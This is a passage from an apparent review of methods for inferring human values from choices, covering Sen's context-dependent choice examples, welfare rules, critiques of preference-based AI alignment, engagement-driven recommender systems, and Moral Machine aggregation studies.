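This result is promising but rests on little data. The paper reports p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test across six sets of rankings, but six comparisons are too few for that test to give such a low p-value. The researchers probably counted 25 repeated fits of the same data as separate results. They also gave CRCS prior information about plausible noise levels, which may explain part of its advantage. The utilities here measure how compact a district looks to people, not which districts they prefer.

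Three further tests, on designing car parts, designing drainage networks and planning chemical syntheses, used simulated people whose choices CRCS generated. These tests show that the method can recover utilities when its theory is true, but not whether the theory is true of real people.

CRCS makes several assumptions. In the experiments on human choices, utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and all menus must have the same size. The networks also need a good description of the menus people are likely to face, which De Peuter and colleagues consider by far the most important of the prior assumptions. The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann still applies, because a person with the opposite utilities who always picked the option with the lowest expected utility would make the same choices, and CRCS rules out such a person by assumption.

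CRCS also assumes that the person perceives every option on the menu, even if only roughly. It cannot represent that she never noticed one of the packs of peanuts. If the menu listed both packs, CRCS would still treat her purchase as evidence that she likes flashy packaging.

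## Sen's last apple: context dependence that expresses a value

In CRCS and the theory of limited attention, a person's choice changes with the menu because of something they failed to notice or could not judge. Amartya Sen described people whose choices change because they have looked at the menu carefully and care about what else is on it.

### The apple, the invitation and the fair settlement

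One of Sen's examples is a guest at a dinner table who sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket held two apples, she would take one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write x for taking nothing and y and z for the two apples, which gives

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

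She picks y from the larger menu and rejects it from the smaller one, so she violates alpha. Adding z also raises the probability that she picks y from 0 to 1, which violates regularity. Yet her behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows the rule she follows. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside choice, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

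In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would stay at home. This also violates alpha. She learns something about her host from what he offers, which Sen calls the epistemic value of a menu.

Bossert and Suzumura explain both of her choices with one ranking of outcomes. She likes tea at a cocaine-free house best, then staying at home, then tea at a house with cocaine. Suppose these are worth 1, 0 and −2 to her. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he keeps cocaine, accepting tea is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so she goes. Once he offers her cocaine, accepting tea is worth −2, so she stays at home.

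Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish menus that change what a person knows from menus that are part of her criteria for choosing. The woman invited to tea does not want to mix with drug users, a criterion she can state without mentioning a menu. If a friend had told her about the cocaine beforehand, she would have declined the plain invitation too. The guest who leaves the last apple follows a rule that refers to the menu itself, so her choice depends on how many apples are left, however much she knows about them.

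Judgements of fairness can also depend on the menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, in which an arbitrator considers how far each side falls short of the best it could have got. Suppose the possible settlements would give Ann and Ben (10, 0), (5, 5), (3, 7) or (0, 10). Each side's best is 10, so the arbitrator picks (5, 5), which leaves both 5 short. If (10, 0) becomes impossible, Ann's best falls to 5. Then (5, 5) would leave her 0 short and Ben 5 short, while (3, 7) would leave them 2 and 3 short. An arbitrator who wants to spread the shortfall evenly switches to (3, 7), which violates alpha.

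Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can even depend on who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but she would not rush to take it herself. A network trained on the chairs she picks would rank the others above the most comfortable one, so an assistant that used the network to reserve her a seat would choose the wrong chair.

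### A decoy that produces the same choices

Suppose the second apple in the basket is bruised. The guest would never pick it over the good one, but while it is there she can take the good one and still leave an apple for someone else. The table compares her choices with those of a shopper choosing between products X and Y, where D is a decoy that is worse than X in every respect.

| Guest's menu | Guest picks | Shopper's menu | Shopper picks |
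|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, good apple | nothing | Y, X | Y |
| nothing, bruised apple | nothing | Y, D | Y |
| nothing, good apple, bruised apple | good apple | Y, X, D | X |

The two patterns differ only in the names of the options, so a network whose utilities depend on the menu can fit both equally well. For instance, in the CDM of Seshadri and colleagues, we can give Y a utility of 1 and X a utility of 0, and let D raise the utility of X by 2. Adding D to the menu then changes the odds of X to Y from 1:2.7 to 2.7:1, and we can use the same numbers for the guest's choices once we rename the options.

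The guest follows a rule of politeness that she would defend if asked. The shopper would probably be embarrassed to learn that a product she never wanted had changed her choice, and most people would call the change a mistake. The uncertain chooser in the theory that De Peuter and colleagues used is an exception, because she can reasonably treat the decoy as evidence about X. Her case resembles the invitation to tea. But if the shopper already knows all she needs to about X and Y, the decoy gives her no reason to switch.

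An analyst who wants to recover values has to decide separately whether to keep each context effect. Removing them all means giving each option one fixed utility. If the guest meets the first and third menus equally often, a logit of this kind gives the good apple the same utility as taking nothing, so it predicts that she will take the last apple half the time, which she never does. A model that keeps every context effect corrects this prediction, but an assistant that shopped with it would buy X whenever D was on the shelf, so a shop could steer its purchases by stocking decoys. The analyst cannot decide which effects to keep from the choices in the table, because those choices are the same for the guest and the shopper.

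### Describing the options differently

One reply to Sen is that the analyst has misdescribed the options, because taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains are different acts. The guest ranks taking an apple while another remains above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple, so she picks the best available act each time. Alpha no longer applies, because the act she rejected is not the one she later chose.

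The same reply works for the shopper, who ranks "X beside a decoy" above "Y beside a decoy" but "Y with no decoy" above "X with no decoy". Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider what happens if the description of every option includes its whole menu. No option then appears on more than one menu, so choices from different menus cannot conflict, and violating the conditions becomes, in their words, "a logical impossibility". Any ranking that places all the options the person picked above all those she rejected will fit her choices.

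Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose to distinguish menus only by features that matter to the person's criteria. For the guest, a basket with one apple differs from a basket with several, but a basket of two does not differ from a basket of five. Some choices would still count as inconsistent, such as taking an apple from a basket of two and nothing from a basket of five. The rule about the last apple could not explain this, because taking one apple would leave others in both cases. The result depends on which distinctions the analyst allows. The method reduces to the ordinary theory if the analyst allows none, and it counts any choices as consistent if the analyst allows all of them. The paper takes the list of relevant distinctions as given, so the analyst has to get it from a source other than the choices.

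Bossert and Suzumura keep the original options and treat the norm as a restriction on the menu. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option forbidden on that menu. The person picks the best option that the norm allows. When one apple is left, the norm forbids taking it, so the guest's choice of nothing reveals no preference. When two are left, she takes one, which reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing. This method separates what she likes from what politeness requires, whereas redescription combines them in one ranking.

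Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. The arbitrator's concern for fairness also does not forbid any settlement outright. Another problem is that the method can fit any choices, because Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden pairs that leaves at least one option on each menu. We can therefore claim that a norm forbade everything the person did not pick.

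In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter limit, that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after refusing Rome. By Broome's test, the two are different only if it is rational for Maurice to care which trip he refused.

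This test separates the guest from the shopper. The guest can rationally care whether an apple remains for someone else. If the shopper takes home the same X either way, she has no good reason to care whether an unwanted product was next to it on the shelf.

To apply Broome's test, the analyst must judge which preferences are rational, and cannot learn this from choices alone. Broome uses this point against the view, associated with David Hume, that rational preferences must be consistent but can have any content. Someone who holds this view cannot justify rejecting any redescription, so the consistency requirement rules nothing out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues can accept a person's own criteria without judging them, but those criteria may be strange. If a shopper cared whether the number of products on a shelf was odd, her choices could pass their test but would probably fail Broome's.

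### A welfare rule without a model of the chooser

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes the rule that x is better for a person than y if she never picks y when x is available.

If the data include every menu, the rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. The person has to pick something from {x, y, z}, and whichever option she picks, the one ranked above it is also available, which contradicts the ranking.

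Applied to the choices of the shopper and the guest, the rule gives these results:

| Comparison | Shopper | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| X and D / good apple and bruised apple | X is better | the good apple is better |
| Y and D / nothing and bruised apple | Y is better | nothing is better |
| X and Y / good apple and nothing | no verdict | no verdict |

The rule does not rank two options when the choices between them conflict. This is cautious, but it treats the guest's politeness and the shopper's mistake alike.

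Its conclusion about the bruised apple may be wrong. The guest turned that apple down once because it was the last one and once because a better one was available. If the basket held two bruised apples, she might happily eat one. A record of that choice would cancel the conclusion that taking nothing is better, but would not establish that she likes bruised apples, because her earlier refusal would still count against them.

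Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard a choice if other evidence, for instance about attention or memory, suggests that the person misunderstood her options. If we discard the shopper's choice from the menu with the decoy, the rule implies that Y is better than X. If we discard the guest's choice from the corresponding menu, the rule implies that taking nothing is better than taking a good apple, although the discarded choice was the only sign that she likes apples. The analyst therefore needs a reason to distrust a particular choice beyond its conflict with others.

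They also distinguish the menu from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the options, which may affect a choice without bearing on what is good for the person. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences alone do not determine which conditions are ancillary, so the analyst must also judge what is good for people.

Other economists, including Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality* (2014), argue that welfare judgements need an explicit model of the chooser. One reason is that the rule treats consistent mistakes as preferences. The shopper who never notices the dull pack of peanuts never picks it, so by this rule the flashy pack is better for her. In the supermarket example of Masatlioglu and colleagues, the rule ranks two products in the wrong order because the customer visits only one aisle. A correct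 model of attention can fix such errors. In the rule's defence, several models often fit the same choices, and an official or an assistant using the wrong one could overrule people who knew what they wanted.

### Whether preferences can stand for values

Even a complete and accurate record of the guest's preferences might not show what she values. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) distinguishes choices, preferences and welfare. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself when he could have lived with Juliet, but he believes she is dead, so his choice does not show that he prefers death to a life with her.

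Hausman treats a preference as a comparison of two options in light of everything that matters to the person, including manners and duties. On this account, the guest prefers going without an apple to taking the last one, even though she would enjoy it. People can also prefer what is worse for them, because they judge badly or are making a sacrifice for others.

Iason Gabriel applied similar distinctions to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people intend or value. Gabriel argues that revealed preferences are a poor target for alignment, because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, and because people with few opportunities may learn to want little. Correcting preferences for missing information would not fully solve this, since a well-informed person could still want to hurt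 someone. Because people also disagree about morality, he proposes looking for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that preferences represent values at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A utility function also ranks every pair of options, but someone who has to choose between a career and a friendship may have no common scale for comparing them. People may have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen calls decisional inescapability, and a choice made this way reveals no ranking.

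Partial rankings, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among their alternatives, avoid some of these objections because they can leave pairs such as the career and the friendship uncompared. But the objection that expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones applies to partial rankings too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than satisfy a person's preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

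Edelman and colleagues (December 2025) add that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Similarly, one group may rank free speech above content moderation because they believe free speech helps a society find the truth, while another ranks them the other way because they believe human dignity comes first. The groups could discuss these beliefs, but the rankings omit them, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

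The missing reasons also matter for prediction. If a modeller gives the guest a utility for leaving the last apple, the model will predict her choices from fruit baskets. But it won't predict that she also leaves the last slice of cake or the last free seat unless it represents what these cases have in common.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which include an account of what a value is and how it differs from a craving, a fad or a slogan. A model might count only criteria that are part of living well, not those that merely serve another end, such as getting rich. It might require a norm to be based on what a community actually does, or accept a new value only if it corrects an error in an old one. Edelman and colleagues compare these requirements to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what anyone says.

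One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews are meant to find out what people would pay attention to in choosing a reply, for example whether it is kind or supportive. A survey of preferences would instead record which advice people favour, and asking for written principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life".

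Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They criticise corrected preferences because each correction depends on a value judgement from outside, but their own proposal also depends on a value judgement to classify love as a value and a fad as something else. They accept this and argue for making such judgements openly. Other people can therefore see and dispute a thick model's assumptions, which is its advantage, but those assumptions still have to be right.

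Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to find out how often researchers substitute preferences for values (*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, August 2026). They report that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in, and only 9% base values on principles.

Smart and colleagues selected papers from works that cite four influential papers, most of which are about training AI systems on human feedback. This probably raised the share that rely on preferences. Some of their other results are uncertain because the readers often disagreed. Pairs of readers gave the same answer for 85.5% of papers on whether values were preferences or principles, but for only 52.8% on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rates they list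 average 70%. The survey is good evidence that many researchers leave "values" undefined, but it doesn't test whether preferences are a bad substitute.

The strongest defence of choices treats them as evidence of values, not as values themselves. Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them when they are well informed, judge well and are choosing for their own benefit. What people say about their values is imperfect evidence too. Edelman and colleagues note that people often use political slogans when they describe their values in their own words, and these may only show loyalty to a group. Choosing usually means giving something up, so choices are harder to make for show.

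Choices can also test a proposed reason. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should take it when she is alone, and leave the last slice of cake when she has company. The decoy should affect the shopper whether or not anyone is with her. An experimenter who varied who was present as well as the menu could tell the guest from the shopper by their choices, but would first have to think of politeness as a possible reason.

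The experiment would not show whether the guest is considerate or only afraid of looking greedy, because she might take the apple when alone either way. To find out, the experimenter could leave her alone with the last apple while other guests wait for fruit in the next room, and assure her that nobody will know who took it. If she cares about the others, she should still leave it.

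## Recommender systems: what people click and what they say they want

Recommender systems choose which posts, films or products people see. Most learn from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Developers who rank posts by predicted engagement rely on revealed preference, because they treat a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Training a network only to predict clicks, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, does not test this assumption.

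### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer only wants her to enjoy the pantry for years and recommend it to friends. The pantry keeps milk in stock and introduces her to new foods she likes. But she can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more large bags, and she eats far more Doritos than she wants to.

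The pantry correctly predicts what she will eat. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state. They compare the task to sonar, where a submarine commander must know how fast sound travels in the surrounding water to calculate a distance from an echo's return time. Similarly, more records of snacking will not reveal regret without a theory of why people eat things they would rather not.

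Algorithms that copy experts have the same problem. Algorithms that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' diagnoses, and some research suggests that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained on these diagnoses also learns the mistakes radiologists make when tired.

The paper's main field evidence is an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, although users said they valued both about equally. The pattern was similar between Hindus and Muslims in India. It did not appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed learned partly from users' automatic reactions.

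Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Even a deliberate preference may differ from a value, as the dispute over Sen's examples showed.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user of a social media feed as two selves:

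- **The impulsive self** reacts to each post. With probability p, the post appeals to it and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the feed.
- **The reflective self** gets an average value v from each post while it is interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it, but it can leave only when the impulsive self is inactive.

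The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and it knows what an average visit is worth. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) posts and then sees another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't want. This gives:

- average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She stays away if the net benefit would be negative. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she wants five posts per visit.

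| Moreishness p | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if feeds differ only in moreishness, meaning how strongly they tempt the user to keep going, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

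If the platform instead found posts that held her interest longer, raising q to 0.875 while p stayed at 0, sessions would again last eight posts, but her net benefit would be 8 rather than 2. Moreishness isn't always harmful, because more tempting posts may also be better. If v = 2 + 0.8p, for example, her net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9.

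The most engaging feed can be worse for the user than another available feed for two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per post, like a long series of tutorials where one short video would do. The second can happen even to someone who never acts on impulse. Engagement is a good guide to what benefits the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a party host can safely keep refilling, unlike crisps.

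The paper does not fit its theoretical model to data from any platform. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

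The table gives the difference between the algorithm's feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological feed's scores.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | 0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of his or her political opponents | −0.17 |
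| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | 0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. Their behaviour therefore favours that feed, but their answers favour it only slightly overall and are unfavourable to its political tweets. Users' choices of whom to follow can't fully explain the extra anger, because the chronological feed reflects those choices too.

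The differences are modest, and the audit covers a single moment in each person's use of the site. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 survey. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between the algorithm's feed and what users said mattered to them. They asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect these values in posts. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the rankings in the feed, using a rank correlation between −1 and 1. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed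 and −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified. For amplified values, it was −0.23 among Democrats and −0.04 among Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 among Democrats and 0.04 among Republicans.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. For each participant, they scored roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with the algorithm's feed, these tweets were less angry and less partisan, and readers reported feeling happier and less angry.

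But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from readers' political opponents. It was also less hostile towards readers' own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. That rule combines what users asked for with a judgement about what is good for public debate.

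The Facebook audit had found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference increased exposure to other groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove the bias. The simulation also drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so few civil tweets from opponents may have been available.

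Stated preferences have other weaknesses. Economists distrust them because they may not predict behaviour, and because people may give the answer they think a researcher wants. They can also describe an ideal that the person does not live up to. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. A service that had chosen films based on the original request would have kept sending ones that went unwatched.

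### Inferring value from return visits

One proposed remedy uses data on when users return to a platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the Twitter study, describe a "System 2 recommender" by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, which models these returns to judge whether the platform's recommendations match users' reflective preferences.

The two-selves model helps explain why this might work. Impulse keeps the user scrolling, but the reflective self decides whether to visit. In the example above, suppose users differ in W, the value of their alternatives. Everyone with a W below 2 uses the platform when p is 0, but only those with a W below 1.25 do when p is 0.75. The platform would then have longer sessions but fewer visitors, a combination that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest reading as a sign of moreish content.

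A user's return shows only that a visit beats the alternative. In the table, the user keeps coming back while her benefit falls from 5 to 2. People may also arrive without deciding to, for instance through a video a friend shared. Because platforms test their algorithms for user retention, Milli and colleagues predicted in the Twitter audit that readers of the algorithm's feed would be happier and less angry. Readers were happier, but they were also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Testing for retention evidently does not remove content that upsets people.

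### Combining clicks with other evidence

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of engagement, since some are more automatic than others. If people click on a type of post but rarely read it to the end, the clicks may be a poor guide to what they want. The researchers also suggest surveying a small sample of users and applying the results to similar people. A survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes don't mind, and the pantry could then treat the two groups differently.

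It is uncertain which behaviours are deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues give commenting as an example of more deliberate engagement, but Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked or reposted matched their stated values much better than the posts they replied to. The correlations for Democrats were 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. People often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues had little data, however. They recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only 6.8% of such acts were replies.

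Many platforms already use both engagement and surveys to rank posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts and use these predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates.

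Anwar and colleagues propose a formal way to combine choices with ratings. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what a user really wants, and a temptation value. Her choices and ratings both depend on a weighted average of the two values, but enrichment counts more in ratings because people usually reflect more when they rate something. As a made-up example, enrichment might have a weight of 30% in her choices and 80% in her ratings.

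| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Comedy | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Reality show | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

She picks the option with the highest choice score, and she can always scroll on her phone instead of watching a programme. If the service recommends only the documentary, she scrolls. If it recommends all three programmes, she watches the reality show. The best recommendation is the comedy alone, which gives her an enrichment of 6. If her alternative were studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, any of the three programmes would distract her, and the service should recommend nothing.

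The service needs to know the weights to work out enrichment from choices and ratings. Suppose two films have choice scores of 7 and 4 and rating scores of 6 and 5.5. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, the first film would be better for her, by 6 to 5.5, but with the weights in the example, the second is better, by 6.1 to 5.6. The scores fit both sets of weights equally well, so the service has to learn the weights from other evidence or assume them. This is a smaller version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring rewards from behaviour.

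Anwar and colleagues report that their method beat recommenders that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Neither test provides an independent check on enrichment, because the simulated users behave as the model assumes and the model treats ratings as partly a product of temptation.

### Inferring motives from everyday activity

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer why people behave as they do from records of their computer use. A language model first writes factual observations, for example that a student asked a chatbot to do her homework. It then groups observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats this step on the proposed motives to reach broader conclusions that cover several days. The student's records might suggest that she wants to learn the subject but has taken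 on too much, so an assistant could protect time for her to study instead of doing the homework.

One observation can belong to several groups, so it can count as evidence for more than one motive. For example, someone who juggles administrative tasks may tend to overcommit if she also volunteers for extra work, or may be putting off something harder if her most important tasks remain unfinished.

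Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings of their method's conclusions and those of an earlier system, on a scale from −3 to 3. Their method scored much higher for depth, 1.17 against −0.37. They say it did not sacrifice accuracy for depth, although its average accuracy score was lower, 1.30 against 1.72. They also built an assistant called Dawn and had it observe 12 people's computer use for at least four days. In 140 ratings of 35 tasks, the actions it proposed based on inferred motives were rated better at addressing people's underlying needs (p = 0.01) and equally useful in the short term.

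The sample is small, and the researchers mention social media feeds only as a possible application. Ratings are also a weak test of a claim about motives, since people may accept a flattering or plausible explanation that is wrong. Checking what the explanation predicts would be a stronger test. If the person with the administrative tasks tends to overcommit, she should accept new requests even when she has no difficult work to avoid.

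## Moral Machine and kidney allocation: choices meant to express moral values

Researchers who study moral choices ask participants directly what a self-driving car or a hospital should do. Unlike clicks on a post, these answers are meant to express values. Participants gain nothing from either answer, so temptation and self-interest should play little part. Their answers may still depend on their mood or on which facts the researchers chose to mention, and two people can give the same answer for different reasons.

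### The Moral Machine data

Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at MIT, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay in its lane or swerve, and each option kills a different group. Visitors decide 13 such dilemmas per session. Each option has 22 features, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 character types, such as girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs. The site collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries.

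*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that one of the Moral Machine site's creators said its purpose was purely descriptive, but that several of them then proposed using the data to automate decisions.

### From 1.3 million voters to one rule

That proposal came from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They used 18.3 million, from 1.3 million people.
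2. Fit a model to each person's answers. It gives a weight to each of the 22 features and to the total number of characters. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its features plus Gaussian noise, as in the probit model.
3. Average everyone's weights.
4. On any menu, pick the option with the highest utility under the average weights.

The car would use this rule only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

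Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the last step is consistent with a vote. They treat the averaged model's probability of each ranking as the share of voters who hold it. If option a has a higher average utility than b, every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The option with the highest utility therefore wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never hurts an option when it rises in someone's ranking. Most common voting rules meet these conditions.

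The averaged model can still give a different result from a vote among the individual models. Suppose option a leads option b by 1 in two voters' models, and option b leads by 3 in a third voter's model. Option b leads by one third on average, so the rule picks it, although option a would get 56% of the votes under the three models together. The third voter has more influence because her answers are more consistent, which need not mean that she cares more.

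Such disagreements were rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But these figures compare models with models, so they don't measure how often the rule agrees with people. Real voters answered about 14 questions each, too few to determine 23 weights. They also never saw more than two options, so the rule's choices from larger menus are extrapolations.

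Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers. Averaging would cancel out random errors, but not a prejudice shared by most voters. The researchers also acknowledge that people may object to considering gender or profession at all.

The rule ranks all options by one fixed utility, so it satisfies both of Sen's consistency conditions, alpha and beta. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this desirable, since a car without this property might make "glaringly inconsistent choices". But a fixed ranking cannot reproduce the choices of Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator, who compares what each side gets with the best it could have got, even if every voter believes in that kind of fairness.

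### Using a network to find missing principles

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the same website's data to explain people's judgements. They kept the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians and compared several models:

| Model | What it takes into account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
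| Utilitarian | a value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | both of these | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with added principles | both, plus principles found with the network's help | 76.8% |
| Neural network | any function of the same information | 76.8% |

Looking up the most common answer to each dilemma would give 80.4%, although Agrawal and colleagues did not test this figure on new data. To improve the hybrid model, they looked for dilemmas where it disagreed most with the network, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added a principle to cover them. They repeated this four times, until the two models predicted about equally well. Then they tested some of the added principles in new experiments.

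They compared the model with the network because the largest mismatches with the raw data can be misleading. In the largest mismatch, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. The network predicted 17%, close to the hybrid model's 12%, so the model needed no correction here. With 649 answers, chance can hardly explain so extreme a result, so a fault in the data is more likely.

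The largest disagreements with the network were more informative. In one dilemma, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. The hybrid model predicted that 70% of participants would sacrifice the person and the network predicted 27%; 30% did. The hybrid model had added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and the sum outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gave the model a separate principle that humans come before animals.

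Later rounds showed that this principle needed an exception for criminals. In a preregistered experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs. Participants also partly excused children who crossed illegally, unless an adult was with them. In a second preregistered experiment, three of the four differences predicted from this finding were statistically significant.

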